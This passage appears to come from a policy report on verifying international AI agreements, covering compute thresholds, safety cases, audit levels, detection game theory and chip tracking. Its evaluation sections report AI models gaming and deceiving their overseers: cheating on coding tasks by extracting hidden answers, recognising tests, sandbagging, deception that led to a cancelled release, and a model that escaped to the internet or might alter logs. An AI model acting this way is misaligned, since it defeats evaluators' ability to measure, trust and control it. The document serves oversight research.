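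The agreement would therefore ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the first by the middle of 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could continue to use existing models. Parties would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence and respond to violations with measures that start with diplomacy and sanctions. The halt could last for decades.

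Scher and colleagues acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks: lost benefits from AI, a risk of authoritarian abuse, the end of America's technological lead, possible leaks of sensitive information, and losses for industry and financial markets. Exemptions for known uses, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, reduce some of these drawbacks, but they do not help a patient whose treatment depends on a discovery that only a more general model would have made. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is and how much of that risk the agreement would remove. If the probability is 10 percent, a halt that works looks worthwhile. It looks much worse to someone who thinks the danger is remote, or who expects the halt to drive the work into secret government laboratories.

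The charge of overreach is strongest against the limits on research. Governments would monitor and interview scientists, probably thousands or tens of thousands, to check that they were not working on forbidden topics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, since perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply is good if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. It is much weaker if either is in doubt, because the surveillance would begin at once to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

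The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has far broader support, with more than 300 prominent signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning prohibitions that apply under any circumstances. Its premise is that even rival governments want to avoid certain disasters, so a short list of prohibitions is the easiest thing for them to agree on. Some of its examples concern how people use AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation. A treaty would need a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body to oversee it.

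The campaign does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. The examples show that defining them would take much work. An AI system that writes part of its successor's code is helping to improve AI, but it is unclear when this becomes "significantly improving" itself, or whether a manager's general instruction counts as authorisation. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists defining, complying with and enforcing such lines among the challenges, and the Global Network Initiative reports that participants at a Geneva event stressed the need for a shared understanding of what a red line is.

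The campaign can answer that definitions normally come out of negotiations. It held six workshops in five countries, and each raised the same six areas of concern, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities. This is useful progress, but it is much easier to agree that help with biological weapons is unacceptable than to agree how much help a model may give a biology student. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) was still calling for red lines in July 2026, when governments gathered in Geneva for the UN's Global Dialogue.

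| | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | A compute threshold, which AI safety institutes would set | 10^22 FLOP for approval, 10^24 for the ban, 16 H100s for declaring a cluster | A listed use or behaviour |
| The largest training runs | Allowed while the institutes are satisfied | Forbidden | Allowed unless they cross a line |
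| Who judges | A network of AI safety institutes | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body | An independent body, still to be designed |
| Duration | Open-ended | Until superintelligence can be built safely, possibly decades | Permanent |
| Main objection | Its judges lack reliable tests | It halts useful progress and restricts research | Its lines are undefined |

### An example clause

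It is easier to judge methods of verification against one specific clause than against three whole treaties. The following clause is less drastic than MIRI's ban and more definite than a red line:

> No party permits a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP to start in its jurisdiction until reviewers have examined a safety case for it. Each party allows verification of both the review and the run.

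The Biden administration used the same threshold for the reporting duties it introduced in 2023. The threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for models with "systemic risk" and a hundred times the threshold for MIRI's ban. Nobody would cross it by accident, because on MIRI's assumptions about chip performance, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about 200 years to reach it.

The clause requires a review, but a government could still let a run go ahead against the reviewers' advice. It could not conceal that it had done so. The clause is therefore weaker than a rule that gives foreigners a veto, but easier to accept. Negotiators who wanted a veto could replace "examined" with "approved".

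They would also have to prevent a developer from stopping a run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and continuing to train the same model the next day as a new project. The MIRI draft counts fine-tuning and other later training as training runs and gives them their own, lower limit. The example clause could instead count the total compute used in all of a model's training. According to Scholefield and colleagues, researchers disagree about whether the total should also include the compute used to run the model.

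Because the review comes before training, the safety case has to describe a model that does not exist yet. It can cover the developer's plans for containing the model, testing it at intervals and stopping if something goes wrong, but including these plans does not settle how convincing the safety case can be.

### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

In a few years, 10^26 FLOP will be enough to train a more capable model than it can today, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that this requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year. The table shows how the compute needed for a run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall at that rate, and how it would fall if efficiency improved sixfold a year instead.

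| Time from now | Compute needed if efficiency triples each year | Compute needed if it improves sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the faster rate, a developer could reproduce today's 10^26-FLOP model after two years with one thirty-sixth of the compute. If the original run used 10,000 chips for 116 days, the later run would need about 280 of the same chips for the same period. The later run would be far below the threshold, and a cluster that small is much harder to find.

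Nobody knows the true rate well enough to write it into a treaty. After three years, the two columns differ by a factor of eight. The threefold figure is also an average, and actual progress can come in jumps. The same 2024 research estimated that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the compute requirement about sevenfold on its own.

How well a compute threshold works depends on which dangers the clause is meant to address. If the largest training runs keep growing, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will still cover each year's most capable models, which are the most likely to do something nobody has seen before. It will miss later models that match the previous year's capabilities with too little compute to reach the threshold. If a danger depends on an absolute level of skill, such as the ability to help make a pathogen, these later models are as dangerous as the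 earlier ones were.

The simplest remedy is to revise the threshold regularly. Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet at least once a year to review it, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. With sixfold annual progress, a threshold that was right at one annual meeting would be six times too high by the next. With a revision every two months, the error would stay below about 35 percent. Diplomats rarely work that fast, so the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days if delay would be dangerous. After that, the change needs the approval of the agreement's Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Either government could therefore restore the old threshold within a month if a lower one would hurt its companies.

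The compute threshold can be lowered only so far, because each reduction brings smaller clusters and more developers under the rules. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they do not think anybody should monitor those. This is one reason they would restrict research, since the threshold would not need lowering if algorithms stopped improving. A compute limit that has to last for decades may therefore depend on research restrictions, the most intrusive part of their agreement.

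The other remedy is to regulate capabilities directly. The threshold proposed by PauseAI, a campaign group, includes models that developers expect to exceed GPT-4, but the group admits that capabilities are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues would also prefer a capability limit, and use compute only because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. A capability trigger is therefore a poor way to decide whether a training run may start.

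A capability criterion could work better after training. The example clause could keep its compute threshold to decide which training runs need advance review, and also cover any model found to have a listed dangerous capability, from the time of the finding and however little compute it took to train. This would bring in some of the followers that the threshold misses. But somebody would have to test models from developers who had never needed permission to train them, and if a developer had already published the weights, it would be too late to recall them.

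## How strong the evidence of safety would have to be

The example clause requires reviewers to examine a safety case before a large training run starts, but it does not specify how convincing the safety case has to be. Reviewers would have to judge whether the developer did what the agreement requires and whether the system is safe. Good records can usually settle the first question, but answering the second means predicting how a system that nobody fully understands will behave.

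A developer can follow safety procedures well and still fail on safety. In September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access through a configuration flaw, even though the company had isolated its training network, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. An inspector using a checklist the day before would probably have recorded the network as isolated, because finding the flaw would have required trying to break out.

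In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that will study its models from inside the company. The commentator thezvi objects, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They may learn a lot about how the models behave without learning whether the company would stop a run when its rules require it. A treaty needs evidence about both the model and the developer's conduct, because a model that is safe only under certain precautions stops being safe when the developer drops them.

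### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits of frontier developers by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes the auditor's confidence rather than the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical duration | Access | What the auditors take on trust | What they can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
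| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with its filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the models' inner workings, safety cases, samples of logs, compute records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, and policies that staff ignore |
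| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including undeclared major training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records from the hardware and inspections at short notice | Very little, apart from well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |

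Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon. They call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and say that states may ultimately need it, for example to verify cooperation between the United States and China on baseline safety standards.

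The lower levels assume good faith. That is reasonable for a company that has hired an auditor because it wants customers to trust it, but rival governments can hardly assume it of each other. AAL-3 looks closer to what the example clause needs. Brundage and colleagues say a typical conclusion at this level is that compute records show no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold. But they admit that a very sceptical party would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, because someone could have compromised the monitoring or several parties could be colluding. A government that hides a project together with one of its companies is colluding in this way.

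States that want an agreement soon would therefore have to use audits designed for mostly honest companies. This is defensible for the example clause, which asks only for a review. Brundage and colleagues think lower levels may be appropriate where a mistaken audit would do less harm, and a state that has only submitted its projects to review loses much less to a cheat than one that has paused its largest projects, which could lose its lead. AAL-2 would also catch carelessness, which can cause an accident as easily as deceit can. Using these audits is much harder to defend for a ban on large training runs, because one hidden project could defeat the ban's purpose.

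Even an excellent audit may not settle whether a model is safe, and this is a bigger obstacle than cost. At AAL-3, auditors can verify every material part of a company's safety case and still miss unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques, the methods for making a model act as its developers intend. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year. By comparison, a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips costs about $300 million at 2025 prices.

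### Building a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where it is already common. A safety case has three parts: a claim about what is safe, where and under what conditions; an argument for why certain facts would make the claim true; and evidence that those facts hold.

For the example clause, the main claim might be that training this model in this data centre, under these controls, poses an acceptably low risk of catastrophe until the next review. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments for such a claim into four categories. The first is total inability, where the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever it tries. Another relies on controls around the model. The table sketches a case that starts with inability and falls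 back on controls.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How a reviewer might attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The model will be unable to cause a catastrophe for most of the run | Tests of its predecessor, and of copies saved at intervals during training | The tests may not bring out everything the model can do |
| If it becomes able, it cannot leave the training environment | Repeated attempts by the developer's strongest existing models to escape | The new model may find a way out that its predecessors missed |
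| If it starts to escape, staff will notice and stop it in time | Drills with staged attacks, and measurements of how long a shutdown takes | The model may hide what it is doing |
| The developer will do all of this | Tamper-proof logs, decision records and staff interviews | The company may have prepared the records for the reviewers |

Reviewers should probably look hardest at the argument that connects these rows. Suppose each of the first three protections fails independently once in a hundred runs. All three would then fail together once in a million runs. But if one run in a thousand contains a flaw that disables all three, the risk is about one in a thousand, a thousand times higher. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable real ones. A shared flaw is realistic, though, because an AI agent that breaks out of its environment may also be able to alter the logs that staff need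 to detect the breakout.

OpenAI now supports something close to the example clause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a partly trained model for completing tasks. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it will be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run.

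In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). So a frontier developer can delay a run to gather evidence and stay in business. But OpenAI's own employees decided when the evidence was sufficient, whereas under a treaty people who work for a rival could examine that decision.

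OpenAI's guidelines also differ from the clause in timing. They leave out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, and they apply once there is a model to test. The example clause puts the review earlier, when reviewers have only the plans and the previous model to study. Negotiators could split the review in two, with a short one on containment before training starts and a fuller one before reinforcement learning. This would give reviewers better evidence, but it would add a second delay that a hostile reviewer could drag out.

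Some people doubt that even a complete set of documents would be enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls OpenAI's list a good one to aspire to, but does not think that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list of known failures provides little information about failures nobody has imagined. Aviation regulators have the same difficulty, but they can learn from decades of crashes, and a new aircraft is usually much like the previous one. OpenAI itself says that new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

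### When a test score decides

A treaty could avoid much of this argument by naming a test and a maximum score. However, the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, show that the score itself can be disputed.

METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

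| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work, so it rules out almost nothing.

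Suppose a treaty required a developer to stop at 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under the other two, although nobody had lied or made a mistake. The treaty would therefore have to fix the scoring rule as well as the limit. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring honest work, but in a treaty it would make a model that cheats more look less dangerous, because its score would be lower. A developer close to the limit would have little reason to stop its model from cheating. Counting cheating as success would remove this incentive, but the score would then partly measure how badly the testers had secured their own software.

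Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that looks for deception in AI models, reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. This does not prove that the model would have behaved worse if it had thought nobody was watching. But states in a treaty need to know how a model behaves in use, and a test is a poor guide to that if the model can tell testing from use. Because the rate rose within a single run, a test that was reliable at the start might not have been by the end.

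A bad test result is more informative than a good one, because a model that deceives its testers has shown that it can deceive. For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor. METR was somewhat reassured by the faults it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol, because they were fairly overt and OpenAI had detected and reported them. It could become more worried, it said, if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. A treaty that required only a clean result could therefore reward the models that are best at hiding their faults.

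### Evidence beyond the score

One reply is to use several kinds of evidence. METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was a sensible judgement, but OpenAI supplied the other scores, and a foreign government would want them from someone else. Harack and colleagues point out that every verification tool is imperfect, so states will often have to combine tools with different weaknesses.

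Apollo's new assessment at OpenAI shows what a good combination of evidence might look like. Thezvi reports that Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A model that recognised every test could make the evidence for the second claim unreliable, but it would have much more trouble doing the same to the training records used to check the first.

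Access to a model's internals helps for a similar reason. METR had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and could read its raw chain of thought, the notes a reasoning model writes while it works. Under AAL-2, auditors would use deeper access to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Chains of thought are useful only while they are honest, so METR praises OpenAI for not training the model against them. A model punished for admitting bad intentions may learn to leave them out. A treaty could forbid such training. It could also require developers to track how often their models recognise tests and to halt above a set rate, as OpenAI's guidelines already recommend.

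The remaining reply is ongoing monitoring. METR thinks testing before release cannot show whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and Help Net Security puts the extra computation at about 20 percent of the amount being monitored. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions lapse automatically when something important changes, such as the model version or its safety settings. Applied to the example clause, this would make approval of a safety case expire if the developer changed its containment plan halfway through the run.

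All three replies improve the evidence by exposing more of the developer's secrets, and the domestic and international cases differ most in how much exposure is acceptable. OpenAI can let six people from Apollo work in its offices for four months under a confidentiality agreement, but the United States is unlikely to offer Chinese inspectors the same terms. A realistic treaty might therefore leave the detailed examination to a domestic body and give other states evidence that it took place. Each state would then again have to trust the other's regulator.

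### One standard and secret questions

Testing standards were on the agenda for the talks in Shenzhen, but they are difficult for rivals to share. If the two governments publish their test questions, developers can train their models on the answers, but if each keeps its questions secret, the other cannot tell whether they are fair. Some questions are also dangerous to share, since a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen shows which steps are difficult.

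OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the capability thresholds would be based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, which avoids dangerous questions altogether. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and at one in five it would have 5, so lower is better. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient each time a model was about to cross a threshold.

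An advantage of perplexity is that reviewers can measure it on almost any text, including news articles written after the model finished training. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. To help establish a common measure, OpenAI published a history of its models' scores, calculated on its own internal code. Because that code is private, it makes a good test that other developers are unlikely to have trained on, but outsiders cannot verify the scores. Perplexity also measures only capability, so a low value might be a reason for reviewers to examine a model more closely, but it cannot show whether the model is safe.

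A more promising approach is for the two governments to share everything about a test except its questions. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices for verification. The governments could publish the capability they are testing for, the tools and number of attempts the model gets, how they treat cheating, and the pass mark. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as hoping that standards will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", and the governments could include much of that in what they publish. Brundage and colleagues propose running the tests in secure environments where the developer can neither see nor influence them, as regulators do when testing car emissions. Doing this without giving the model's weights to a foreign government is a separate technical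 problem.

Each government would still suspect the other of writing questions designed to fail its companies' models. They could check for this by trying both sets of questions on an older open-weight model, which each can download and test without revealing anything about its own country's models. If the model appeared far more dangerous on the American questions than on the Chinese ones, the two sets would not be equivalent, and the governments could argue about the difference before any company's project depended on it. They could also publish old questions once they had replaced them. Similar results on an old model don't guarantee similar results on a much more capable one, so the governments would have to repeat the comparison with each new generation.

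## Why a promise about AI is hard to verify

Even a fair, shared test is useless for a model that nobody submits. Before a government agrees to restrict its own developers, it will want to know whether it could detect cheating by the other side, and how soon.

### How detection makes restraint possible

The usual argument for verification assumes that both governments would prefer mutual restraint to an unlimited race, which is expensive and dangerous. But each also fears being the only one to comply. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a government that pauses alone loses security for as long as its rival continues. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does best by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Detection changes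 the choice because a government that expects its rival to notice a violation and resume racing can't count on getting ahead.

Suppose a government that cheats gains g if undetected and loses l if caught, both relative to complying. If the chance of detection is p, its average gain from cheating is (1 − p)g − pl. Complying is better when this is negative, which happens when p is greater than g/(g + l). With g = 4 and l = 6, the chance of detection has to exceed 40 percent, so a verifier could miss more than half of all violations and still deter cheating.

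If a state breaks an agreement, any penalty has to come from other states. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority enforces arms control, so states generally rely on reciprocity. Reciprocity can also destroy an agreement that everyone is keeping, since a government that assumes its rival is cheating has a reason to cheat too. Verification therefore has to reassure governments that others are complying, as well as deter them from cheating.

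### Why a decisive lead raises the standard

If g rises to 54 while l stays at 6, the required chance of detection rises to 90 percent. A government might put the gain that high if it believes that the first country to build a much more capable AI will dominate the others. The required chance can rise even if the inspectors and the violation stay the same. A heavier penalty could lower it again, but l would have to be 81 to bring it back to 40 percent, and a country with a decisive lead may be hard to punish.

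The speed of detection also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements based on verification alone would become unstable and dangerous if key states thought a brief breach could win them a decisive advantage. But if breaches were detected almost instantly, a cheating state might have only hours to gain that advantage.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) accounts for whether cheating is detected in time. In its main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer, and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if the rival doesn't answer and loses it 1.5 if a race follows, so a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating a loss on average. But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent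 of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that chance to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

Both countries also keep adding computing power during a pause, so the later a follower starts cheating, the faster it catches up with the leader. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months if cheating starts when the pause does, and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. The necessary monitoring therefore becomes more expensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. The payoffs are illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts, but the same problem arises wherever computing power grows and monitoring doesn't become cheaper. If merely passing the rival were decisive, no amount of monitoring would work between equally capable countries, because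 a cheat would be ahead as soon as it started.

### Whether cheating would pay at all

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of a race to superintelligence. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals might attack the project before it finished, and losing control of such a system would threaten the country that built it. Each state would then prefer to hold back as long as it believed the other was doing the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

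With these payoffs, a government that cheats on a compliant rival loses 8 even if nobody notices. Verification only has to reassure each government that its rival may be complying, because restraint is the better choice whenever the government puts the chance of that above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

The main question is how dangerous leaders think winning would be. Katzke and Futerman themselves imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent risk that China will build one if America does not. Such a government would go ahead because it would see that as the lower risk. Negotiators cannot see what the other side believes about these risks, so it seems prudent to design verification for a rival that would like to cheat.

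A government may also enter talks without wanting mutual restraint. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage as reasons to negotiate, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's approach to the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, reviews a century of arms control agreements, and the book's foreword concludes that American faith in rivals' compliance has repeatedly put the United States at a disadvantage. This history is a stronger reason to avoid relying on trust than to reject verification.

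### Openness that weakens security

The first of three difficulties Harack and colleagues identify is the tradeoff between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider it the main obstacle to arms control, because for some weapons no level of openness satisfies both sides. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, one of which has since collapsed.

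According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus and help foreign powers attack him. A government may therefore act as if it were cheating for reasons unrelated to the banned weapons. This conflict between inspection and security is milder when the information is less sensitive, when inspectors learn little beyond what they came to check, or when the rival's spies already have the information.

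Civilian uses make an AI agreement harder to verify. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), as summarised by Katzke and Futerman, argues that verifiers need more access when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and that this access exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread in the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions apply to general-purpose AI. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect arms control for AI as a whole to fail, but think a superintelligence project would be distinct enough to control.

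This favours narrow rules such as the example clause, but the separation is incomplete because developers use the same chips for research and for serving customers.

### Proving that nothing happened

A government can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has no similar way to prove that it lacks one. Under the example clause, a developer could show reviewers the safety case and records for a declared training run, but no document could show that the same country hadn't carried out a second run elsewhere.

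Harack and colleagues describe how Verifiers cope with this. Verifiers test the specific claims a state has declared and separately search for things it left out. They can also use the fact that the supply of chips is finite, so every chip with a known use is one fewer for a secret project. But *How to Catch a GPU* puts the number of chips that nobody can trace on the order of a million, and ten thousand chips of the kind assumed earlier could complete a 10^26-FLOP run in about four months.

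A state that has the chips for a secret data centre still needs somewhere to hide them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could conceal a frontier-scale data centre on the seabed, but that this would be very expensive and satellites would have a good chance of detecting the construction or maintenance. An honest state still has the harder task, because it has to persuade others that it has no such site.

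### Computation that looks the same from outside

Nuclear inspectors can often measure what they are looking for. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, they used radiation detectors to tell one type of missile from another by the neutrons it emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable measurement that experts on both sides would accept as evidence of future harm.

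AI is also unusually hard to observe. Harack and colleagues explain that many different chips can do the same calculation, and one chip can do many different ones. A satellite image may show the size of a data centre, but not whether the machines inside are training a weapons system or answering customers' questions. Verifiers would also have to deal with millions of chips of different designs, and the equipment changes quickly.

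Deleting a model is harder to verify than destroying a missile, which inspectors can watch being cut up, because a developer that deletes a model's weights in front of them may have kept a copy. Even if spies find the copy, their government may keep quiet, because revealing the evidence could expose how they got it.

### False alarms

Gan's model assumes that every report of cheating is true, but real checks make mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 data centres are breaking the rules, and a check catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the compliant sites. It would flag 90 sites that are breaking the rules and 495 that aren't, so only about 15 percent of the 585 flagged sites would be cheating.

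A country with 100 honest sites would expect about five false alarms in every round of checks. A government that treated every flag as a violation would usually accuse an innocent operator. If it responded by resuming the race, it could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

A second check helps. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it will again flag 81 of the 90 cheats but only about 25 of the 495 honest sites, so about 77 percent of the sites that fail both checks will be cheating. Independence is hard to achieve, though. If an honest site fails the first check because it uses an unusual amount of electricity, it will probably fail a second check that also relies on electricity use.

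Requiring two failures means the Verifier catches 81 percent of cheats instead of 90. That is more than enough when the standard is 40 percent, but too low when governments believe a lead would be decisive and the standard is 90 percent. Agreements with the highest stakes therefore have the least room to reduce false alarms this way.

### What states could verify today and in five years

Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions, so that their conclusions will still hold if AI develops in ways that make verification harder:

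- Developers can split the training of a large model across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres need checking too.
- Algorithms may improve rapidly.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may need to regulate even those secret uses in detail.

They then judge whether states could verify different families of agreement immediately, and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort.

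| Family of agreement | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Work towards a common international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
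| Regulate data centres | Set rules for the computations they run | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that shares knowledge or chips must accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them, and five years of work does little to change that. The largest improvement is in the regulation of data centres, the family that includes the example clause. States could exchange safety cases now, but by this assessment they could not yet verify that all large training runs had gone through review.

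The assumptions about technology and secrecy are pessimistic, but the five-year column also assumes that governments will fund the work and cooperate on it. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that without political will, most AI computation will remain unverifiable. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker (2025) similarly finds that confident verification of large-scale AI development needs significant research progress. Negotiators therefore can't rely on the "yes" for data centres yet, but it is a reason to start building the tools.

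### Agreements that nobody can verify

Several agreements without verification have been useful. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors because governments thought it impossible to hide a naval build-up. Before the INF Treaty, states checked nuclear arms agreements only by their own means, such as satellites. In all these cases, states could see a great deal without each other's help. Harack and colleagues doubt that outside observation alone would be enough for rules about AI computation.

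The Biological Weapons Convention is a better test, since it has no verification system. Harack and colleagues explain that the great powers accepted this partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously. For chemical weapons, which they considered more useful in war, states waited decades until they had solved the verification problem. If g is only 0.5 and l is 6, complying is the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds about 8 percent, and defectors and spies might provide that chance without inspectors. But every state has to see the gain as small. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme.

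Unverified promises about AI can therefore help where governments have little to gain by breaking them. The understanding on human involvement in military decisions may be such a promise, if neither Washington nor Beijing wants a machine to start a war. Skipping the review in the example clause would be more tempting, since it could save months in a close race. A ban on large training runs would be the most tempting to break, and a government that kept the ban on trust alone might discover its rival's violation only after falling behind.

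## How chips and data centres could be found and counted

A government that wanted to skip the review in the example clause would still have to do the training somewhere, on chips it had bought, made or smuggled. Most verification proposals therefore start with hardware. AI chips are expensive, specialised and hard to make, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm without a foreign government noticing. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). These factories depend on lithography machines from a single company, ASML of the Netherlands.

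Locating the chips is useful even before anyone can check what they are computing, because it limits how large a secret project could be.

### How large a hidden project would be

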